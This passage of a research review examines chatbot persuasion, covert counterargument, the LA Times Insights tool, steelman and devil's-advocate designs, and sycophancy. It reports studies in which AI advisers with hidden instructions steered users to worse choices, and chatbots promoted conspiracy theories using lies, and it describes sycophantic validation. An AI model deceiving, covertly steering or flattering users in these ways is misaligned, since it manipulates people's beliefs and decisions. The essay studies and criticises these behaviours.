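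Chance may partly explain why openness reduced the effect so much more here than with conspiracy theories. Allowing for sampling error, disclosing the instructions reduced the effect by between 4.4 and 9.2 points, while the results of *Just the Facts* were compatible with a reduction of up to 6.1 points. But even a 6.1-point reduction would have left the conspiracy conversations with nearly half of their effect, so the two results only just overlap.

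The notices also differed. In *Just the Facts*, people learned only that the AI would try to change their minds. The card in the later experiment revealed an instruction to hide the goal. Anyone who read it learned that a campaign was trying to deceive them, and so had good reason to distrust everything that followed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the concealment.

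Telling users about a chatbot's instructions probably weakens persuasion more when the chatbot has picked facts to suit a side than when a single checkable fact answers the question. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a new tax and ten against it. A chatbot instructed to support the tax will present five of the first ten, and it would do the same if the tax were a bad idea. A reader who knows about the instructions should therefore give the list little weight, even if every item on it is true. By contrast, if a rod held up the flag on the moon, that explains why the flag seemed to wave, whatever the chatbot's motives. Nobody has directly tested whether disclosure affects the two cases differently. A simple test would be to show the same card disclosing the chatbot's instructions before both kinds of conversation.

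If this is right, it is good news for designs that leave users in control. A chatbot that announces its disagreement would lose little influence when it corrects a factual mistake about nuclear power. It would lose more when it pushes a view on whether to build reactors, because people resist that influence once they know about it, but that decision is not the chatbot's to make.

People who saw the instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot. They weren't significantly angrier, and anger was low in every group. That looks more like scrutiny than reactance, but participants had to stay for at least two rounds of conversation, whereas angry people outside an experiment could leave. Seeing the instructions also led people to judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and favour stronger penalties for it.

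### Arguing without saying so

A company worried about such reactions might want to include the opposing case in ordinary conversations without telling users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

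The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

This doesn't mean a hidden argument is a tenth as convincing as an open one, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the user to mention the policy, while everyone in the open conversation encountered the arguments directly. Most people presumably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. But a real product would also have to wait for the topic to come up. Covert counterargument fails the standard for user control, and on this evidence a company would gain almost nothing by using it.

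Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because people can decline an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot. Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar point in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* about the lack of visible effects outside such studies. By the same reasoning, the 20 percent drop in conspiracy belief is a poor forecast of what would happen if debunking conversations were simply available, because people can decline those too. The people most likely to start one already have doubts.

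Hidden influence can be much stronger when people seek advice before making up their minds. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Some of the advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. They shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Between 76 and 87 percent of people still called these advisers helpful.

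These participants had asked for a recommendation, so the adviser could give one immediately, and they had less reason to defend a position than someone with a settled view on economic policy. The comparison also shows that user satisfaction is a poor measure of hidden steering. A company could truthfully report that most users found its chatbot helpful while the chatbot was giving them bad advice.

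### The same method in reverse

If conversations change beliefs by supplying relevant facts, claims that only look like relevant facts could change them too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The researchers told chatbots to argue for or against the theory, and allowed them to lie. Both kinds of conversation changed beliefs substantially, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective. People rated the chatbots that promoted conspiracies as more informative and more collaborative, and came away trusting AI more.

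This may be because hardly anyone can check so much information while reading it. The original version of the conversation in *Just the Facts* contained about 26 factual claims. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's advantage over champion debaters and professional canvassers came from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Someone reading 26 claims in a few minutes has to judge most of them by how specific and consistent they sound, and invented claims can sound specific and consistent too.

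Short replies are also easier to check than long ones. If the reply links to its sources, someone can look up two claims about the carbon emissions of nuclear plants in the time it takes to read 24 more.

In the experiments on promoting conspiracies, debunking still had some advantages. Arguing against a theory led to large changes of mind more often than arguing for it, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments. When participants wrote mock social media posts afterwards, the debunking conversations improved the posts substantially, while the promoting ones had little effect on them. The choice of model also mattered, since GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory.

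A simple instruction to provide only accurate information made the chatbots far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. A false theory usually needs false evidence, so a chatbot limited to accurate claims soon runs short of arguments for it.

That protection is much weaker for questions like whether to build nuclear plants, where each side has enough true points to fill a one-sided answer. It also matters who decides which beliefs need rebutting. The researchers decided this themselves in the conspiracy experiments and relied on the consensus among academic economists in the economic one. A company that built the same feature into a chatbot would be deciding for all of its users, so they would need to be able to see when the chatbot was arguing with them and tell it to stop.

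## Opposing views added automatically: the Los Angeles Times "Insights" tool

In March 2025 the Los Angeles Times began attaching opposing views to its own opinion articles with a tool called Insights, which caused a scandal within a day. The tool showed these views to anyone reading the articles, whereas the people in the debunking experiments had agreed to a conversation. An opinion column is a little like the answer to a motivated query, since it argues for one side and many of its readers presumably chose it because they agree.

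### What the paper launched

Patrick Soon-Shiong, the medical entrepreneur who has owned the Los Angeles Times since 2018, announced Insights on 3 March in *A letter to readers* (Soon-Shiong, 2025). He wanted readers to see a range of views beside the writer's own. The tool covered some articles labeled Voices, the newspaper's category for columns, editorials, reviews and anything else written from a point of view. For each article, it produced a political rating, a summary of the writer's ideas, and a list of "different views on the topic" with links to sources.

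The ratings had five steps from left to right and came from a partnership with Particle, a start-up founded in 2024 by former Twitter engineers. Perplexity, an AI search company, supplied the technology that identified an article's ideas, according to TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*. Soon-Shiong gave more credit to Graphene, the paper's own content management system. Reilly's *The LA Times' new AI tool sympathized with the KKK* reports that he told CNN Graphene judged an article's slant word by word and drew on decades of the paper's archives. No editor or journalist read the results before they went online, and a notice above them told readers that the editorial staff hadn't written them.

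*Don't like a columnist's opinion?*, an Associated Press story on Click2Houston, reports that readers had to click a button to use Insights. The button took them to the bottom of the page, according to *The end of the op-ed* (Walfisz, 2025). The paper had automated the writing of the opposing views but let readers decide whether to look at them. By the standard of control used so far, this does about as well as any design could, because the button was visible and easy to ignore, and the column itself stayed as the columnist had written it.

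Most of the tool's output was dull. When the columnist Matt Lewis argued that callousness was central to the second Trump administration, Insights added a note that supporters of restricting birthright citizenship and refugee admissions see the restrictions as protecting American workers. Lewis, who calls himself a Reagan Republican, liked the feature and thought its counterpoints "very fair". He was amused that it had rated his column "center-left".

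### The column on the Klan in Anaheim

On 25 February, a week before the launch, the columnist Gustavo Arellano wrote about the removal, 100 years earlier, of four council members with ties to the Ku Klux Klan in Anaheim, California. He called the Klan "a stain" on the city's past and argued that Anaheim should remember it. On 4 March the tool added different views to the column. According to one, local histories occasionally present the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change rather than as an openly hateful movement, "minimizing its ideological threat". According to another, critics think talk of the Klan distracts from Anaheim's present identity as a diverse city.

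Ryan Mac, a New York Times reporter, noticed the additions and posted about them. Within hours, the Los Angeles Times removed Insights from the column but kept it on other articles. News outlets reported in headlines that the paper's AI had defended the Klan, and some readers cancelled their subscriptions.

Arellano thought the headlines were wrong. In a second column on 7 March, he pointed out that news reports had left out the note's last four words, about minimising the threat, as TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter* recounts. With those words included, the note criticises the local histories for playing down the Klan, which was roughly Arellano's own argument. But he called the other two notes on his column "wildly out of context", according to a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Hector Becerra, the paper's managing editor, later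 told staff that the note hadn't defended the Klan but that its roundabout wording had led people to misread it.

Arellano and Becerra are right about the sentence, but the heading above it also contributed to the problem. Readers expect views listed under "different views on the topic" to differ from the columnist's, so a sentence reporting that some histories excused the Klan looks like an argument for excusing it. If the same sentence had appeared in the summary of Arellano's own ideas, probably nobody would have complained.

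Soon-Shiong told CNN on the day of the removal that he had not seen the column or the AI's response to it. He said taking the notes down proved the system had "checks and balances", and called the incident a good lesson in the limits of AI. The Decoder's *LA Times AI tool lasts just one day* reports that the newsroom's union had already objected to publishing "AI-generated analysis unvetted by editorial staff". The union's vice chair, Matt Hamilton, argued that the money spent on the tool could have gone to journalists, who had received no cost-of-living increase since 2021, according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Newspaper Owner’s AI Bot Defends KKK*.

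The owner's defence is weak, because a reporter at a rival newspaper caught the problem. Soon-Shiong also said that people oversaw the tool to some extent, but would struggle to validate every response in real time at that scale. It isn't obvious that the scale was so large. Suppose the paper publishes 20 opinion articles a week and the tool adds three opposing views to each. An editor who spent five minutes checking each view and its sources would need five hours a week. If one view in 200 were bad enough to embarrass the paper, then without these checks it would publish one about every three weeks. Checking the views added to older articles would take longer, but the paper could have left those articles out.

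### What became of it

A month later, Becerra told staff that the paper had "moved on" from the "bias meter" Soon-Shiong had wanted, a graphic showing an article's slant, and thanked God that it had never appeared. CNN had reported in March that the meter was part of the launch, an understandable mistake because Insights did give each article a political rating in words. In April, Insights was still giving these ratings, calling Lewis "center-left", and the paper was still using the tool on opinion pieces but not on news.

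In July 2026 the Los Angeles Times website still had a page, *L.A. Times Insights*, that described the feature in the present tense and invited feedback. The paper therefore probably never formally withdrew Insights, but the page is weak evidence that new columns still carry it, because such a page can stay online after the feature is no longer used.

### Which faults could a reader's control have cured?

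The Klan note made Insights famous, but critics were complaining about several different things, and a button helps with very few of them.

The tool seems to have looked for opposing views on every article it was given, whether or not reasonable people disagreed about the subject. Some columns have no reasonable opposing case, and a system that has to fill a list will fill it with something irrelevant or offensive. The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic give their chatbots make exceptions for this reason. Readers can choose not to open the list, but they can't tell beforehand whether it contains a serious argument or a weak one the software produced to fill the space. The solution is to let the system return no opposing views when it finds no serious ones.

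The sources were another problem. According to Reilly, a review by Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, found that Insights sometimes cited mediocre or disreputable sources, listed the same source twice, or attached a citation to a point the source didn't make. The last mistake is the worst, because a link makes a claim look checked. A careful reader could catch it by following the link, but most people won't open every source, and those who want a reason to reject the column have little incentive to check a reason they have just found.

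Opposing views can also mislead by what they leave out. Scott Jennings, a Republican consultant, wrote an article for the paper about Donald Trump's response to the Los Angeles wildfires. The tool rated the article centrist, and its opposing view didn't mention that Trump had threatened to withhold federal aid unless the city's leaders met his demands. That was probably the most useful fact for the other side. A reader who opened Insights for the best case against Jennings would have thought that case was weaker than it is.

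The columnist had no right of reply either. PC Gamer's *The LA Times gives mealy-mouthed AI the last word* complains that the tool's claims went unchallenged and appeared to be as well founded as the writer's own reporting. Arellano could answer because he had a regular column and the story was national news, but a guest contributor would have had neither. Readers could choose whether to see the tool's objections, but they had no similar control for seeing the author's answer. A second button might have helped by opening that answer, or at least by showing which of the opposing points the article had already addressed.

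Lastly, no one took responsibility for the text. No named person had written it and, according to the notice, neither had the editorial staff. When a human columnist gets the Klan wrong, readers know whom to blame, and an editor has usually read the piece first. The paper instead relied on readers to report errors, which works poorly when the feature is optional. If only one reader in 50 opens the opposing views, only one in 50 can notice a mistake in them, so errors are likely to last longer when the feature is easier to ignore.

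Readers who had no interest in Insights could choose not to press the button. Arellano compared the tool to a comments section, which people can take or leave, and that is a fair comparison for someone reading his column. It works less well for the people who were angry. Many of them had never opened the article and saw the note in a post or a news story, which didn't give them that choice. They objected that a newspaper had published it at all.

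### The trouble with the ratings

Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab argues in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad* (2025) that the political ratings make opinion pieces less persuasive by making it harder for readers to change their minds. A conservative who starts to agree with a column about housing, and then learns that it is rated "left", has to accept both the argument and the discomfort of siding with the other team. DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan messages about ChatGPT weakened its arguments in a similar way. If the same thing happens with columns, the ratings worked against the opposing views, which invited readers to reconsider.

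The ratings may also have been wrong. AllSides, a company that rates political bias in the media, looked at 33 of the articles and placed more than a third of them further left than the tool had. It suggested that the tool's ratings made the paper look more balanced than it was. AllSides isn't a neutral judge, because it sells a competing product and had advised the paper until the month before the launch. There is also no correct answer to check either set of ratings against. But the two systems disagree often enough that readers shouldn't rely on either one's labels.

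### Anger is not a measurement

None of this shows whether Insights changed what anyone believed. No published experiment compared people who read a column with the opposing views to people who read it without them, and the newspaper's management didn't answer the Associated Press when it asked how readers were responding. The tool may have made its users better informed, but it's also possible that hardly anyone pressed the button.

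The cancelled subscriptions are also hard to interpret. More than 7,000 readers, almost 2 percent of subscribers, had already left in October 2024 after Soon-Shiong blocked the paper's endorsement of Kamala Harris for president. Many of those who remained suspected him of courting Trump, and an AI-generated note that seemed to play down the Klan confirmed it for them. If a publisher they trusted had run the same note, they might have dismissed it as a glitch. Public anger like this harms a publisher, but it is weak evidence of how readers react to the opposing views themselves.

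### Two earlier products

Facebook had tried something similar, with opposing material written by people. In December 2017 it stopped putting red "disputed" flags on stories that fact-checkers had rated false, and showed related articles beside them instead. One reason was that a red flag might entrench people's beliefs, an effect that later experiments mostly failed to find. Another was that related articles could appear sooner, because they required one fact-checker and a flag required two. Facebook reported that people shared a false story less often when it came with related articles than with a flag, although they clicked on it about as much. In the later experiment in Kenya and Nigeria, neither flags nor related articles affected sharing, so the advantage may be small.

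Facebook's users had less control than readers of Insights, because the related articles appeared whether or not users asked for them. But Facebook's design avoided most of the faults above. It added an article only where a fact-checker had found something to correct, and that article had an author and a publisher who could be held accountable for it.

Microsoft's search engine Bing took a different approach in the same month. For some questions with more than one defensible answer, such as whether kale is good for you, it began quoting a passage for each side from websites that Bing rated as reputable. Microsoft explained how the system worked but doesn't seem to have published any results on how it affected users' beliefs. The closest evidence is Leung and Urminsky's caffeine test of Bing's later AI-assisted search, which had discouraging results.

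Bing's feature was meant to show two sides only when it found reputable sources for both, a condition that Insights apparently lacked. This rule would keep a newspaper's tool from inventing an opposing view for most columns that don't need one. It might not have helped with Arellano's column, though. He complained that respectable local histories had been making excuses for the Klan for a century, and software that judges sources by their reputation could well have accepted those histories.

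## Steelman features: AI that builds the strongest opposing case or stages a debate

In Insights and Bing's two-sided answers, software selected which articles and questions got a second side. A steelman feature can leave that choice to users, who ask for the best case against their own view. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a "devil's advocate button" on every social media post. Pressing it could show opposing posts or articles, generate an AI-written reply, or bring in a volunteer who has signed up to defend the opposing position. Other designs add an AI devil's advocate that raises objections during a conversation, or stage a debate between AI personas, invented characters with different jobs and opinions.

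### What makes a case a steelman

Someone who asks "why is nuclear energy bad" and then presses a steelman button might get a list of counterarguments: nuclear plants emit little carbon, kill fewer people than coal plants and run in any weather. These points are true, but an opponent of nuclear energy can dismiss them one at a time.

A steelman would connect the points. It might start with a windless week in winter, when wind turbines and solar panels produce little. Countries without enough storage or hydropower often burn gas or coal then, which warms the climate and pollutes the air, so doing without reactors also leads to deaths. In a good version, the AI would also concede that many recent nuclear plants have cost far more than planned, and explain why supporters expect costs to fall if builders repeat one design. An opponent could still reject this argument, but would have to find the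 step that was wrong.

People who support nuclear power are the best judges of an AI-written case for it. A fair test would mix AI-written cases with cases by real supporters, then ask other supporters which ones they would endorse and what was missing. Opponents' ratings can't replace theirs, because people who reject a view may accept a weak version of it as accurate.

AI-written cases might well fail this test. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by language models with those by human writers in 195 New York Times debates. Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments appeared only once, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. Most of the models' arguments overlapped with something a human had written, so they were real positions, but the same few kept recurring. The models' essays also took a strong stance less often, 63 percent of the time compared with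 76 percent for the human essays.

The comparison is a little unfair, since editors presumably pick writers who disagree with each other, and the models weren't prompted to make the strongest case for one side. Still, a supporter who mainly cares about not depending on imported gas might not recognise their own view in a hedged essay about carbon.

### A debate between AI personas

In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a staged debate on 40 people at a university, later excluding one because of faulty eye-tracking data. Each participant explored eight topics, such as whether humans should colonise space and whether schools should ban TikTok. For four topics, participants used a debate system built on GPT-4, which generated personas with various professions. Each persona contributed one argument per round, and participants could edit, replace or delete the personas.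 For the other four, participants used ArgumentSearch, a search engine that shows excerpts for and against a proposal side by side. Both systems offered opposing views, so the experiment tested whether a debate works better than side-by-side search results, not whether opposing views help at all.

An eye tracker recorded how long participants looked at arguments on each side. Participants also rated their position and their confidence on five-point scales before and after each topic. The researchers multiplied the number of steps a person moved from their original position by their average confidence.

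| Measure | Side-by-side search | Persona debate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on opposing arguments, adjusted for the number of personas | 54.5% | 52.4% |
| Average movement away from the original position | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the movement was small with both systems. One step at middling confidence scores 3 points, so the averages amount to one such step for every six to eight topics.

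The attention figures make the debate look more balanced than it was. To compare the two systems fairly, the researchers divided the attention each side received by its number of personas. A participant who chose three personas who agreed with them and one who didn't, and read each for 20 seconds, would be recorded as giving each side 50 percent of their attention, although only a quarter of their reading time went to the opposing side. The researchers also left out the debate's most complete failures, the topics where a participant had read only one side, which they traced to people choosing personas from that side alone.

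Participants chose an average of 0.91 fewer opposing personas per debate (p = .002). Those who chose a larger share of opposing personas changed their minds more, but this may be because people who are open to persuasion choose more opponents. Shi and colleagues conclude that participants used their freedom to avoid challenging views. That is plausible, but the personas had job descriptions and no stated positions, so participants had to guess who would disagree with them. GPT-4 may also have generated more personas who shared the students' opinions.

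The paper's most hopeful claim is that the debate had a "buffering effect" on people prone to confirmation bias. People who scored as less open-minded on a questionnaire generally paid less attention to opposing arguments, and this pattern was weaker in the debate. But the evidence for that difference is thin (p = .085 for reading time and .15 for the number of times people looked), so it does little more than justify a larger experiment.

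In interviews, participants trusted the search results more than the personas because the results linked to articles, but found them harder to read. They found the personas easier to relate to, although later rounds became repetitive. One participant liked a persona of a cosmetics representative who contradicted herself about animal testing, because "that's what they would actually say". This would be stronger evidence that the persona was realistic if it came from someone who worked in cosmetics.

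### Reading both arguments before questioning the AI

A shorter version of a debate gives the user one argument for each answer before they talk to the chatbot. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people and difficult questions with two possible answers. Each person got four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, questioned an OpenAI model, and then answered again. Half of them read an AI-written argument for each answer before questioning the model.

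Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

| | Read both arguments first | Went straight to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 73% | 69% |
| Final confidence in the model's answer, for someone who began at 50% and shifted by the average amount | 74% | 83% |
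| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, and anyone who had accepted all the model's original answers would have scored 75 percent. The arguments did make people more cautious about the model. This seems to have helped on the questions the model had got wrong, where readers of both arguments were more accurate, but that comparison was exploratory. Across both groups, people answered only 72 of those 192 questions correctly. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had given the right answer once the participant started asking about the question.

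People who read both arguments were more cautious, but their stated probabilities were less accurate. Recchia and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model being right three quarters of the time, so trusting it made people more accurate. A less reliable model might have reversed the result. The researchers also compared how far people moved towards the model's right and wrong answers, and found no sign that the arguments helped people tell them apart. The arguments may therefore have encouraged doubt about the model in general more than doubt about its wrong answers.

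### Devil's advocates in groups

Groups have long appointed a member to argue against whatever the others favour. That person often lacks conviction and may worry about annoying colleagues, a worry an AI wouldn't have.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 350 people in 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw an algorithm's prediction, discussed the case and voted. In some groups, a devil's advocate built on GPT-3.5 challenged either the algorithm or the group's majority view. It either posted three questions at the start or took part throughout.

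Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the one that challenged the algorithm throughout the discussion made groups more accurate than groups without one (p = .047). This is weak evidence, because if none of the four had any effect, at least one would still reach that level about one time in six. The versions that challenged the majority, which are closest to a steelman of the view a user rejects, made no detectable difference.

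Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in groups without a devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made people uncomfortable. The devil's advocate also sometimes repeated itself, and one participant suggested ignoring it.

A newer system improved decisions much more, but it did more than raise objections. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose between candidates for a university job. Each member had some information that the others lacked, so the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing it. The AI summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It wasn't told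 which candidate was best. With the AI, 56.5 percent of groups chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6 percent without it.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the three kinds of help. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the AI were far more likely to vote unanimously, whether or not their choice was the best one. Part of the improvement may therefore come from members agreeing more, which summaries would encourage and objections presumably wouldn't. In a larger experiment with 1,475 people, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) found that an AI facilitator got groups to share more information but had no significant effect on their decisions.

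An AI devil's advocate may help people who already disagree with the group, even if it doesn't improve the decision. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups, each with one participant playing a junior employee among three seniors. When the AI posted its own counterarguments, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. In another version, juniors could also send the AI their objections privately, and it reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors then contributed more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The disguise didn't protect them as the researchers had hoped, which is another reason to prefer that the AI openly raise its own objections.

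*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that a bot increased the variety of arguments in discussions by adding missing ones, even when it was labeled as AI. Participants noticed the new arguments but didn't think the discussion had become more open to different viewpoints.

### Arguing with an opponent

A one-to-one argument is closer to the experience of using a steelman button. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that opposed them, agreed with them or gave a balanced view. Respectively, 59, 33 and 31 percent changed their opinions.

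The opposing chatbot had a significantly larger effect than the balanced one, but with fewer than 30 people in each group, the size of the difference is very uncertain. A third of people also changed their opinions after talking to a chatbot that agreed with them, so much of the change probably wasn't caused by hearing the other side. And changing more minds doesn't necessarily give people more accurate beliefs. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, impartial examples helped people more than contradiction did.

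*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) bears on whether users should write the steelman themselves. Some people argued for their own side against an AI opponent, while others had to argue for the side they rejected. Those who defended their own side moderated their opinions more and also came to see their opponents more favourably. The effects, relative to writing an essay without an AI, were 0.43 in Cohen's d for opinions and 0.33 for feelings about the other side. Opinions on three other issues didn't change, so the exercise seems to have moderated people's views on one subject without making them more open-minded in general.

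This is encouraging for designers, because people who oppose nuclear power would probably rather defend their view than write a speech in favor of nuclear power. A chatbot could offer to argue the other side, let the user reply, and stop when told to.

### Who would press the button?

A steelman that appears only on request leaves users fully in control, but as with any opt-in feature, people with motivated queries may not use it.

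Overall usage figures could hide this problem. Suppose 1,000 people ask slanted questions, and 100 of them hope for a particular answer. If 2 percent of those 100 press the button, compared with 10 percent of the rest, the company will count 92 presses and might consider the feature fairly popular, even though only two came from people with motivated queries.

The persona debate provides some direct evidence about whether people would use these features. Participants could have as many opponents as they liked, and they chose slightly fewer opponents than allies. One said, "I'll keep generating a persona until I find one with an opposing view", and several others said they looked for opposition mainly when they felt strongly. However, they were in a laboratory with a machine recording their eye movements, which gave them a strong incentive to look fair-minded.

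Figures from everyday use are less direct. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In 30 percent of them, users told Claude how to interact with them. Some of these instructions were like "Push back if my assumptions are wrong", but others asked Claude to explain its reasoning or say what it was unsure about, so the share asking for opposition must be smaller. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8 percent of conversations and checked facts in 8.7 percent. Anthropic counted only conversations with several exchanges, and the rates would probably be lower among people who ask one question and leave.

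These percentages are far below the 84 percent of people who told Leung and Urminsky that they were interested in a "Search Broadly" button. Reading a good argument against one's own view takes more effort than saying yes in a survey. A participant in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) doubted that an AI devil's advocate was worth using if the outcome would be the same without it, since "it's better to use less energy".

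A company could make the request easier without forcing anyone to read the result. Under the list of faults, it could add a link labeled "Read the best case for nuclear power", so that the request takes one click. That label is probably better than "Challenge my bias" because it describes the text and doesn't imply that the user is biased. It also works for the student preparing a speech against nuclear power.

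### Two good cases for a settled question

Steelman features carry a particular risk of false balance, because a language model can write a fluent case for almost anything. A convincing case from a model is therefore very weak evidence that its conclusion is right, but readers may not allow for this.

Suppose someone who is 95 percent sure that nuclear power causes fewer deaths than coal per unit of electricity reads a convincing AI-written case for the opposite. If the AI can write a convincing case for 95 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false ones, the existence of this case should lower their confidence only to 94.7 percent. If they instead believe the AI could do this for only 30 percent of false claims, their confidence will fall to 86 percent. The calculation leaves out any new facts in the text, which could be a good reason to reconsider if they are accurate.

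Debate can still help people with factual questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after an AI debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, even if they started with strong beliefs. This suggests that hearing two sides doesn't always leave people more confused. However, as Recchia and colleagues explain, researchers in many such experiments assign the single adviser a side, so it argues for the wrong answer half the time. It is much easier for a debate to outperform that adviser than to outperform a chatbot that gives its best answer, which is what most people would otherwise use.

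Shi and colleagues suggest marking how reliable each argument is, or admitting only arguments that meet a minimum standard of evidence. On a settled question, the personas might then all accept the same conclusion and differ only in their reasons for it.

They also point out that fringe arguments have legitimate uses. A science teacher may want the best case for a flat Earth to answer it in class, and a novelist may need it for a character. A chatbot can write it for both, provided it makes clear that the case is wrong and where it fails. If someone merely presses a button for the other side of a settled question, the chatbot would be more honest to reply that there is no serious opposing case and explain why some people believe otherwise.

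## Chatbots that disagree, and whether people keep using them

Someone who dislikes being contradicted can switch to a chatbot that agrees with them. If enough people did, balanced answers would mainly reach those who need them least, and companies would have a commercial reason to stop providing such answers. Several experiments have tested which kind of chatbot people prefer, and the results depend a good deal on what participants could compare the chatbot with.

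### Three experiments on politics

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people talk briefly with chatbots. They instructed one chatbot to validate the participant's view of a political issue, and another to question that view and open the person up to other perspectives. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments. The first, with 1,083 people, covered gun control and used GPT-4o. The second, with 1,019, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and used GPT-5. Both also included a chatbot without special instructions. The third, with 1,183, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and separated the effect of facts from the effect of validation.

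Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About ‘AI Sycophancy’*, reports that the sycophantic chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable one made opinions 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group, so disagreement seems to have moderated people's views. But the shifts are small, and they may not have appeared every time. Conlon and Schwardmann, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, write that, across the three experiments, sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots "sometimes" shifted attitudes, while standard ones had no effect.

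People consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones, and chose them when they could. They also considered the sycophantic ones unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side.

Even a careful thinker could reasonably apply some of this double standard. Suppose a user is 90 percent sure of their view and thinks a chatbot is as likely to be biased as fair. They expect a fair chatbot to reach the right answer 80 percent of the time, and a biased one to support either side equally often. If the chatbot agrees with them, the probability that it is biased falls to 40 percent, and if it disagrees, that probability rises to 66 percent. But someone who is 90 percent sure for bad reasons will make the same calculation.

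Balanced defaults are a problem on divisive subjects because people who think one side is plainly right may see a fair summary as slanted. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that chatbots also correct fewer misconceptions when they seem biased.

### Facts change opinions, validation is enjoyable

In the third experiment, some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots supplied facts, and others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme opinions than people who talked to the disagreeable one. When the chatbots supplied no facts, Iyer reports no difference in extremity. How much people enjoyed the conversation depended on validation rather than facts.

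Suppose an opponent of nuclear power tells a chatbot that they worry about the waste. The chatbot calls this an understandable concern, then lists leaks, delays and cost overruns. These results suggest that the list would be the main reason the user's opinion grew stronger, and the kind remark the main reason they found the conversation pleasant. A designer could keep the remark and add carbon emissions and the death rate from coal to the list. This approach seems promising, but Rathje and colleagues did not test a chatbot that combined validation with facts from both sides.

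An experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference, supports the same conclusion. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) randomly gave people search results for or against the system, in a neutral or highly sycophantic tone. The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller but statistically significant effect of its own. Both effects were weaker among people who had already come across ranked-choice voting.

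Batista and Griffiths found a similar pattern with their number puzzle. In the conversations that Conlon and Schwardmann analysed, the share of arguments supporting the user's leaning best predicted the effect on decisions, followed by agreement and then flattery.

The effect of tone on attitudes to ranked-choice voting is still a reason for some care. If friendliness makes people more receptive, it could help them consider counterevidence fairly, but it could also make them more receptive to a one-sided list. A company that keeps its chatbot friendly therefore has more responsibility for the facts it presents.

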